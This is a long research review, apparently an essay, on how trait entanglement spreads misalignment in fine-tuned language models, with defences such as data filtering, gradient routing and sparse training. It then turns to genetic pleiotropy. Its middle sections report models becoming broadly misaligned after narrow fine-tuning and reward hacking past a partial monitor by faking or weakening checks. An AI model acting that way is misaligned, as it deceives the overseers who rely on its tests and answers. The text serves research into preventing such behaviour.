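The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The two newest models had the smallest shifts, but that may not mean they are more resistant. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In 48 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, their setup added no matrices to the part that moves information between tokens, so the training may have had less effect. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, and some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence.

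Models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour often behaved badly in different ways. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions. In the median pair, the two models differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, about four times what random variation in the test items would produce. Traits therefore shift together only loosely. Each model was fine-tuned only once per dataset, so some of the differences could come from chance in training.

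### Overlap with harmful features

Superposition offers one explanation. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, start from the standard model of activations as sums of feature directions. Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the activation h a distance α along the direction for insecure code:

Δh ≈ α d_insecure

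The strength f of any other feature j, with direction dⱼ, then changes by

Δfⱼ ≈ dⱼ · Δh ≈ α (dⱼ · d_insecure)

This is the same interference that steering causes, except that training makes it permanent.

To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 latents most associated with each of insecure code, secure code and toxic text. They then measured how close each code latent was to the nearest toxic latent. The last column counts misaligned answers after training on insecure code.

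| Model | Secure code to toxic | Insecure code to toxic | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 81 |

In every model, insecure code overlaps more with toxic text than secure code does, and within the Gemma family the number of misaligned answers rises with the overlap. But overlap can't be the whole cause. The pattern doesn't hold across families, since Llama has the largest overlap but fewer misaligned answers than gpt-oss. Training Gemma 2 2B on secure code, which hardly overlaps with toxic text, also produced 56 misaligned answers.

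Minegishi and colleagues also used the overlap to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code and removed the half whose latents lay closest to the toxic ones. Misaligned answers from Gemma 2 2B fell from 87 to 57, compared with 84 after removing a random half and 59 when a language model chose what to remove. The filtered model predicted insecure code about as well as the one trained on a random half, so the filter didn't work just by preventing the model from learning the code. But they never moved two features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed, and they describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

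The overlap seems to come more from related meaning than from crowding. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions per layer, so the nearest of 100 random directions to any given direction would have an overlap of about 0.05. The secure-code latents overlap with the toxic latents by about that much, and the insecure-code latents by four times as much. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that people often discuss bad coding practices in hostile language, so training places their features close together. Widening the layer would reduce accidental overlaps but wouldn't necessarily separate features that the training text links. Crowding alone should also strengthen harmless features as readily as harmful ones.

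Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that similarity also predicts which questions a model will answer badly. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, both of which make the correlation look stronger, but it was negative in all 12 combinations. Rewriting the same training content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

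### A shared persona

Another explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a feature that already governs many behaviours. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every dataset caused broad misalignment. Asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. To find out what had changed inside, they took four steps:

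1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, and run it on the model before and after fine-tuning.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most on the test questions.
3. Add each latent's direction to the original model and subtract it from the misaligned ones. Keep the latents that cause misalignment when added and suppress it when subtracted.
4. Read the texts that activate each remaining latent.

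They concentrated on the ten strongest latents. The strongest responded to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play such a character, so they called it the toxic persona latent. Several others responded to sarcasm. The toxic persona latent distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training data was wrong, this latent was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

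Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during its original training on a large body of text. A character who gives bad advice makes the wrong answers in the dataset more probable, so strengthening that character lowers the loss. It also strengthens the character's other habits, which is an example of shared use.

Evidence from open models supports the idea. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in four open models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Nadaf found a set of persona directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning by comparing its activations on identical text after instructions describing the speaker as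 reckless or careful. Adding these directions to the model that had not been fine-tuned this way made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

Li and colleagues dispute the idea of a single evil persona. In fine-tuned models, harmfulness was clearly related to the distance between a prompt and the fine-tuning data, but in models instructed to be evil, it had no consistent relationship to that distance. This difference rules out a persona that switches on equally for every question, though fine-tuning could still strengthen a persona feature more on prompts that resemble the training data.

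Their ablation experiment is harder to reconcile with a universal misalignment direction. They fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model reduced the figure to 1.30%. Removing instead the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. The medical advice direction had a similarity of 0.77 with the financial advice direction and −0.04 with the insecure code direction.

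Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that several features are involved. Strengthening the toxic persona latent led to illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while strengthening a satire latent did lead to factual errors. A few partly shared features would fit both sets of results and also explain why Domingues and colleagues found different profiles even when the rates were equal.

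### Why training finds the broad solution

A shared feature explains how a model could become broadly misaligned, but a model could also learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Without the penalty, the models became broadly misaligned. This general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, withstood disturbances better and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary text.

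Suppose, for example, that a model already has a direction that makes any advice more reckless, and that a shift of 1 along it is enough to produce the answers in the dataset. Making only medical advice reckless might require a shift of 3 along a direction that the model barely uses. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so it reaches the general solution sooner. The dataset contains only medical questions, so training on it doesn't penalise recklessness on other subjects.

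In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on general questions at the same or lower training loss. The experiment covered only one dataset and one kind of adjustment, but it suggests that training rarely finds the narrow solution by accident.

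This account is compatible with the persona explanation, since a persona feature may be what makes the general solution easy to learn. The two explanations differ on whether the narrow habit can survive without the broad trait. If the model can give bad medical advice only through the persona, blocking the persona should remove both. But if the model can learn the narrow habit separately, a good defence should leave that habit in place.

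### When unlearning a behaviour spreads

Removing a behaviour can change others, just as adding one can. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to make two open models stop declining requests in one sensitive area. The models also became less likely to decline requests in areas the researchers hadn't targeted, and the effect spread further when the target was a broad category. General knowledge scores didn't reveal these changes, partly because the researchers stopped training before those scores could fall much.

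Adding examples of proper refusals from the affected areas to the retain set restored much but not all of the lost caution. The areas that lost the most tended to be those whose internal representations had been most similar to the target's beforehand. This favours overlap in meaning as the explanation, because a single refusal mechanism shared equally by every area should have weakened by a similar amount in all of them. But there were only two target areas and two models, so the pattern could easily have other causes.

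### Keeping the traits apart

The broad trait is sometimes easy to reverse after training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and misalignment almost vanished. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but some of the narrow habit outlasted the broad trait: after longer retraining, the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Not every quick recovery is genuine. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes a similarly fast one largely to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, its models could be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

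Preventing the spread during training gives a clearer test. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B:

- A prediction penalty raises the loss whenever the model's predictions on the training data move away from the original model's.
- Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training only. The direction already supplies the bad trait, so the weights have less reason to change to produce it.
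- Inoculation prompting does something similar with words, by instructing the model to be malicious during training only.
- Selected good data adds 5% more examples, chosen because misaligned models find their answers much less probable than an aligned model does.

The figures below are averages over four harmful datasets (code, legal, medical and security). A perfect defence would bring the first column to zero and leave the second unchanged.

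| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Prediction penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Selected good data | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Selected good data nearly eliminated the broad trait and left the narrow one intact, which supports the claim that a separate narrow solution exists. Its main drawback was that about 13% of answers to general questions were incoherent, fewer than with no defence but far more than the original model's 1%. The prediction penalty blocked unrelated learning. A model trained on arithmetic with swapped operator meanings got 30–38% of answers right without the penalty and 0–1% with it. Persona steering interfered with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed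 at 66% with steering, while the same training without it raised accuracy to 91%.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), holds chosen directions at zero during training so that the model can't lower its loss by strengthening them. When Nadaf did this with the persona directions, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The score for the narrow habit also fell, from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf measured the habit with the same alignment scores as the broad trait, so the two results aren't independent, though they would be consistent with the model needing the persona for both. Similar retraining stopped Enkhbayar's model from writing insecure code but modestly reduced its general coding ability.

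The timing and form of the intervention both matter. Projecting out Nadaf's directions only after training removed about a third of the misalignment, and editing them out of the finished weights produced no lasting reduction. In an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf describes, subtracting a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, possibly because the weights changed to compensate for the subtraction.

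A gentler method penalises only increases in the harmful features. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected latents that could both cause and reverse misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. For a latent that rises with misalignment, they added to the training loss

λ × average of ReLU(z − z₀)²

Here z is the latent's activation in the model during training, z₀ is its activation in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the latent stays at or below its original level. Latents chosen using bad financial advice also worked for five other subjects. On average, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The transfer between subjects suggests that they share features. The model could still do the narrow task, which again shows that a model can have that trait without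 the misalignment.

Under prolonged training, misalignment returned even with the penalty in place, apparently through other features or layers that could produce the same behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues report that the narrow solution Soligo and colleagues found similarly turned into the general one after a little more training without the penalty. A developer who separates two traits this way would therefore have to retest for the broad one after every later round of fine-tuning.

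## Training a network so that one capability can be cut out

Edits to a trained network are limited by how training arranged its capabilities, and further training can undo the edits. A developer who knows in advance which capability should be removable can keep the subject out of the training data or train the network to store it in a part set aside for deletion.

### Where skills end up by default

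Ordinary training gives a network no reason to keep each skill in its own neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on two puzzles about strings of ones and zeros. For each puzzle, the network had to tell whether nine particular digits contained an odd number of ones, and the two puzzles used different digits. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first puzzle, removing as many as they could while brief retraining still restored that skill. Retraining could often recover part of the second skill too, so the remaining neurons held some of both. The amount of overlap depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks the two skills were cleanly separated.

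They also tried to turn Llama 3.2 1B into a specialist in Python code by deleting the neurons that seemed to contribute least to predicting Python, then retraining on Python. Deleting neurons at random worked just as well after a moderate amount of retraining. Either the model has no distinct group of Python neurons or the scoring method couldn't find it. They didn't check whether the retrained model had lost its other abilities.

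### Leaving the subject out of the training data

Filtering removes documents from the training data before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. Even two-stage filtering of all the training text used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

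The biology questions came from WMDP, the set of questions on hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on them, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the list of options. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests. Training had a main phase and a shorter final phase with more scientific text, and the filters could differ between phases.

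| Filter | Hazardous biology, from a list | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then two stages in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored at about chance on the second test, but on the first, where the answer options may still have contained clues, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. General knowledge barely changed. One filtered model scored 1.8 points higher on average than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of that gain came from a single test of predicting a passage's last word, so it may be luck.

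The blocklist is imprecise. On a test set in which just over a third of the documents were hazardous, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Applied to the main training data, it removed 8.42% of the documents. Removing only those that the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not would have reduced this to 0.94%. If that is close to the true share, about eight in nine of the blocklist's removals were unnecessary.

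Filtering smaller pieces of text discards less useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They labelled single tokens instead of whole documents, then left the medical tokens out of the loss. In one variant, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than models trained with document filtering.

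The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of about 30. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on less closely related subjects.

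Leaving a subject out of the training data could also block skills that build on it. Michaud's team trained networks on a puzzle that combined four simpler ones. When the training data included the simpler puzzles, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one. Without them, none of the 40 did, even after two billion examples. The researchers call the task contrived, and the general scores above show little sign of this effect. However, a broad test might miss the loss of one advanced skill.

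Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for keeping out habits. O'Brien's team tested models that other researchers had trained on text with toxic and harmful content filtered out. These models didn't consistently resist later harmful training better than unfiltered ones. The team suspects that a model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost any text. The team's own filtered models could still use hazardous information included in the prompt.

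### Reserving part of the network

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the relevant text. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains on that text but controls which weights learn from it. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) and used it to delete biology from their Wikipedia model in these steps:

1. In each layer, reserve 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology.
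2. Sort the articles into three groups. The first is those labelled as biology. A random tenth of the rest counts as safely non-biological, and the remainder counts as unlabelled.
3. On a biology article, run the whole network and calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change for each weight. Then set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the reserved part, so that only the reserved part learns.
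4. On a safely non-biological article, switch off the reserved part while the network makes its predictions. The rest then has to learn to manage without it.
5. On an unlabelled article, train normally.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Steps 3 and 4 make the sharing mostly one-way. The biology neurons can use general features, such as grammar, that the rest of the network computes, but the rest of the network has to work without the biology neurons. Deleting them should therefore do little harm to the network's other capabilities.

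Shilov's team compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. For each kind of text, they estimated how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to do as badly as each of these models. A penalty of 95% means that the ordinary model would need only 5% of the computing power.

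| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the filtered models were trained on other subjects in the time saved. On neighbouring subjects, SGTM's penalty was larger than the weak filter's and smaller than the strict filter's. Some of the 38% probably reflects successful removal, since medical articles contain biology that SGTM was meant to remove and the weak filter left in. The loss figures can't separate this from the removal of medical knowledge that a developer would want to keep.

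The deleted biology was also hard to restore. When Shilov's team retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text, the SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens to match a model whose biology knowledge was never removed. A model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles activations, needed 13 million. The model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 92 million, and the one trained on weakly filtered data needed 85 million, so SGTM did not clearly beat filtering on this test.

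Results differ on how much more durable filtering is than unlearning. O'Brien's filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on hazardous biology, more than ten times as many as methods applied after training withstood. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering withstood only about 1.5 times as many tokens of further training as the unlearning method RMU, while replacing medical tokens with placeholders withstood 13 times as many. Dropping the biology articles from Wikipedia removes most of its biology because articles mostly keep to one topic, but a document filter probably misses more in ordinary web pages, which mix subjects.

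### When the labels are incomplete

SGTM mainly improves on filtering when some of the target text is unlabeled. If a filter misses a document, the whole network can learn from it. With SGTM, the reserved part of the network tends to learn much of the missed document's content, an effect called absorption.

Labelled articles make the reserved neurons respond more strongly to biology than the general neurons do. Unlabelled biology articles probably reinforce this difference, because the gradient for a weight leading out of a neuron is proportional to the neuron's activation. Suppose that a reserved neuron responds to biology with an activation of 3, while a general neuron responds with 0.1. If their outgoing weights feed the same later neuron, an unlabelled biology article changes the reserved neuron's weight 30 times as much.

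Shilov's team measured the effect by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the ability to use Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.7%, compared with 100% for text that a filter misses. For the largest model tested, leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

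But Spanish is an easy target because many of its words never appear in English text. The direct evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. Unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than English did, but it changed the general weights almost as much as English did. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of these changes matters as well as their size.

### Testing whether entanglement causes the damage

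Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to test whether entanglement itself makes unlearning more harmful. They kept the data and the unlearning method fixed and changed the model, whereas earlier studies had changed only the data or the method.

The first of the six models had ordinary training throughout. The other five used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. All six kept the reserved part, so they still contained biology knowledge when unlearning began.

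To check that the models differed, the researchers took last-layer activations for biology passages and for passages on other subjects, and measured how far apart the two groups were. By three statistics, the separation grew with the share of SGTM steps, most sharply between 40% and 60%. Medicine, chemistry and environment also separated from the remaining subjects, though only a quarter to a third as much, perhaps because the reserved part absorbed some of their biology.

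Each model then went through three kinds of unlearning. The first combined gradient ascent on biology with ordinary training on other subjects. The second, weight divergence regularization, trained on other subjects while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third was RMU. None of the methods used any information about the reserved part. The researchers repeated every setting five times and compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which raises perplexity by about half.

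| Method | Damage in the most entangled model relative to the best-separated ones: other subjects | Medicine, chemistry, environment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence | 1.3 times, within the margin of error | same order, within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

With gradient ascent, the models split into two clusters between 40% and 60% SGTM steps, the same range where the separation measurements split. This is good evidence that the two are connected, because there is no obvious reason for a general side effect of SGTM to jump in that range. The RMU results fit this pattern less well, since the model with only 20% SGTM steps did as well as the best-separated ones.

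The choice of method mattered far more than the separation. Even without separation, RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to other subjects as weight divergence did. But Shilov's results suggest that RMU does so little damage partly because it leaves the knowledge easy to restore.

The experiment shows that the way a model was trained can change how much collateral damage the same unlearning on the same data causes. It is less certain that entanglement is the reason, because SGTM changes several things at once. It moves biology knowledge into a few known weights, so the knowledge is more localized as well as more separate. It also trains the rest of the network to work with those weights switched off, which could make the network more tolerant of damage to them, regardless of how its activations are arranged.

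The models probably also differed in how much biology they knew. Before deletion, Shilov's standard SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. If Wybitul's best-separated models were similarly weak, the same rise in loss may not represent the same amount of forgetting. Matching the models on their initial biology loss would control for this difference. The researchers also trained only one model at each level, and entanglement varied with the starting weights in Michaud's puzzles. Repeating the training with several sets of starting weights would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

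### Sparse networks

Unlike SGTM, which separates one subject that the designer names, sparse training tries to make all of a network's skills easier to isolate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models in which most weights are exactly zero. Barez and colleagues explain that the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights remain.

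*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* looks for the smallest set of connections, called a circuit, that can carry out each of several simple tasks. It reports that these circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Cutting out a circuit also destroyed the model's ability to do its task. Showing that a removal is clean also requires measuring the effect on other skills, which may use the same connections. A smaller circuit doesn't guarantee less sharing, since a sparse network also has fewer connections to divide among its skills.

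*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that a single weight can play a different role in each of many circuits.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the wider network has many more weights to store and train, nearly all of them zero. The OpenAI researchers also trained linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. These could help people study an ordinary model, but they don't make its weights any more separate.

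Researchers can add a milder form of sparsity to a network that is already trained. Michaud's team continued training their puzzle networks on the first puzzle only, with a penalty equal to the sum of the lengths of all the neurons' weight vectors. Two neurons with weight vectors of length 1 incur a penalty of 2, while one neuron with the same total of squared weights incurs a penalty of 1.41, so training with this penalty tends to put a skill into fewer neurons. Afterwards, the team could delete more neurons without losing the first puzzle, and no amount of pruning recovered the second. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same penalty made pruning less harmful but slightly worsened the model's predictions of Python code.

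### Removable modules for unwanted habits

A developer can also add new parts to a finished model and route unwanted learning into them. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did this to stop models from learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original weights and gives every layer two small sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags some of the attempts that cheat. Flagged attempts update only the neurons that will be deleted, and all other attempts update both sets.

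In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine numbers to reach a target, and to submit its solution along with a program that checked it. The model could cheat by submitting a check that always passed, by removing a rule from the check, or by solving an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first. When the researchers lowered the reward for flagged attempts, the model stopped submitting checks that always passed and instead removed a rule in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, it submitted checks that always passed in up to 38% of attempts during training, and deleting the extra neurons brought all cheating down to nearly zero. On a version where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

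Absorption probably doesn't explain this result. The model already earned full reward from the detectable trick, so it had little to gain from discovering the others. Undetected cheating hardly occurred, and the kept neurons had little of it to learn from. In some smaller experiments, the undetected kinds of cheating did occur throughout training, and GRAFT still reduced them. But Ward and colleagues found a much weaker version of the gradient pattern that Shilov's team had seen.

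GRAFT can cause collateral damage too. Training on honest attempts updates both sets of neurons, so some of the skill the developer wants may end up in the neurons that are later deleted. To prevent this, the researchers also trained the model with only the kept neurons active, on tasks where it couldn't cheat or where they penalised detected cheating. Leaving out this extra training made no significant difference in the number puzzle, but it reduced performance on the intended task to almost nothing in two of six toy tasks and to below the untrained model's level in another.

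In another test, a model with 32 billion parameters learned programming by imitating recorded work, half of which involved cheating. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When later told to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT did so in none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated in about 30%. Without that instruction, GRAFT had no clear advantage over most other methods. Each result comes from a single training run.

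### Deciding in advance

All these methods except general sparsity require someone to choose the target before or during training. If a developer discovers a new dangerous ability afterwards, they have to retrain the model or unlearn the ability with the methods used on any finished network. Shilov's team repeated their Wikipedia experiment with military subjects and got similar results, but they reserved space for only one subject at a time. Reserving space for dozens would require much more labelling, and the model might lose more general knowledge with each one.

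Strong separation also makes the network worse at the subject before anything is deleted. Ideally, one training run would produce both a full model for trusted biologists and a safer one for everyone else, but a biology penalty of 85% before deletion makes the full model of little use to them. When Shilov's team let biology articles update more of the shared weights, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, while the penalty after deletion was still 88%, somewhat less than filtering achieved.

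The largest gap in the evidence concerns model size. The SGTM biology experiments used models with 254 million parameters, too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge, so the experiments measured only how well the models predicted text. GRAFT has worked on much larger models, but it can delete only what the new neurons learned. Anything the original model had already learned remains in its frozen weights.

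## How organisms lose traits whose genes do other work

Many animal lineages have lost a fin or a limb while the rest of the body stayed intact. Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, makes such losses difficult. Suppose that losing a trait would give an animal 2% more surviving offspring, but the mutation that removes it also weakens the heart, which reduces surviving offspring by 5%. The net effect is a 3% loss, so natural selection eliminates the mutation and the trait stays. Another mutation that removes the same trait but reduces surviving offspring by only 0.5% through its other effects would spread. Whether a trait disappears therefore depends on which mutations are available as well as on how useless the trait has become.

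### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher described this problem geometrically. His model treats an organism with n traits as a point in n-dimensional space. Another point is the optimum, the best combination of traits for the environment, and fitness falls as the organism's distance d from it increases. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum. The classic version assumes that every mutation affects every trait, which is called universal pleiotropy.

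Let u be the cosine of the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum. The new squared distance is d² − 2dru + r², which is smaller than d² only if u is greater than r/2d. A random direction in n dimensions has a u close to zero, with an average square of 1/n, for the same reason that random features overlap very little in a wide layer. Treating u as normally distributed gives

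chance that a mutation helps ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A mutation with r/d = 0.2 has a 42% chance of helping an organism with 4 traits, 31% with 25 traits and 16% with 100.

Very small mutations help almost half the time, however many traits there are, but their advantage is so slight that the mutations are often lost by chance. Disabling a gene is seldom a small change. With 25 traits, a mutation as large as the distance to the optimum helps about 0.6% of the time, and one more than twice that large can never help. In 2000 the geneticist H. Allen Orr used the model to show that adaptation slows as the number of traits grows, which he called the cost of complexity. *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) explains his argument.

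Limiting each mutation to a few traits doesn't always reduce the cost of complexity. Suppose an organism with 100 traits is equally far from the optimum in all of them, and a mutation of size 0.2d affects only 25. Those 25 traits account for a quarter of d², so within them the organism is d/2 from the optimum. The mutation is 0.4 times that distance, and the formula gives a 16% chance that it is beneficial, the same as for a mutation of that size affecting all 100 traits. If the 25 traits account for the whole distance, however, the chance is 31%. Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, concluded that this kind of modular pleiotropy reduces the cost only to a limited extent. By this arithmetic, it should help most when a new environment makes one part of the body unsuitable and leaves the rest close to ideal.

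### How many traits a gene affects

Biologists disagree about how common pleiotropy is. In the universal model, every gene affects every trait at least slightly, while in the modular model, each gene affects a group of related traits. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as a separate trait. One analysis of UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic data, found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the human genome. Another, which first grouped correlated traits, found signs of it in 5.4% of the genome. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, cite both figures and say that recent studies favour the modular model.

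Yeast allows a more controlled count. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* (Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements of 167 features of cell shape, such as size and the angle of the bud, in 374 strains descended from a cross between a yeast found near an oak tree and one from a wine barrel. Of the 41 stretches of DNA that affected shape, 36 affected more than one feature. The median was 5 features and the maximum was 73. These counts may be too low, because small effects are easy to miss, or too high, because some features aren't independent. For instance, a larger cell has a longer outline.

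The yeast study compared genetically identical cells to find out which traits were independent. If two traits vary together even in identical cells, either one influences the other or something else influences both. Biologists call this vertical pleiotropy. In horizontal pleiotropy, a genetic difference links traits that would otherwise vary separately. Both were common in the yeast. A mutation that removes one of two vertically linked traits will usually change the other, but if the link is horizontal, a different mutation may remove one trait without changing the other. The links also changed with the stage of cell division, drug treatment and genetic background, so a mutation with few effects in one setting could have many more across all of them.

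In *Natural variation in Drosophila shows weak pleiotropic effects* (2022), Christodoulaki, Nolte and colleagues measured the harmful effects of pleiotropy without counting traits. They kept separate populations of fruit flies in a hot laboratory for more than 100 generations. All the populations adapted, but through different sets of gene variants, which should have had different side effects. The researchers then mixed pairs of populations in a 15 to 85 ratio and let them breed for another 29 generations.

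A fly with one copy of a variant often escapes harm that two copies would cause, and variants from the smaller group mostly occurred as single copies. If the side effects were harmful, those variants should have spread, and they did, throughout the genome. They spread more when the two populations had adapted through more different variants. The estimated harm was much smaller than the advantage the variants gave in the heat, though the design can only give a lower bound on the harm.

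Other work measures complexity gene by gene rather than for the whole organism. Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, grouped the genes of mice, fruit flies and yeast by how harmful mutations in them tend to be. Mutations did more harm in genes that were more active and had more connections to others, which are signs that a gene influences many traits. Fisher's model fitted the differences between genes better than the differences between species. Adaptation tended to be fastest in genes under intermediate constraint, whereas it would decline steadily with constraint if complexity simply slowed adaptation. Barbitoff and colleagues similarly found that natural selection removes harmful mutations most strongly from highly pleiotropic genes, yet these genes also show more signs of recent adaptation, so pleiotropy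 makes change riskier without preventing it.

### How sticklebacks lost the pelvis

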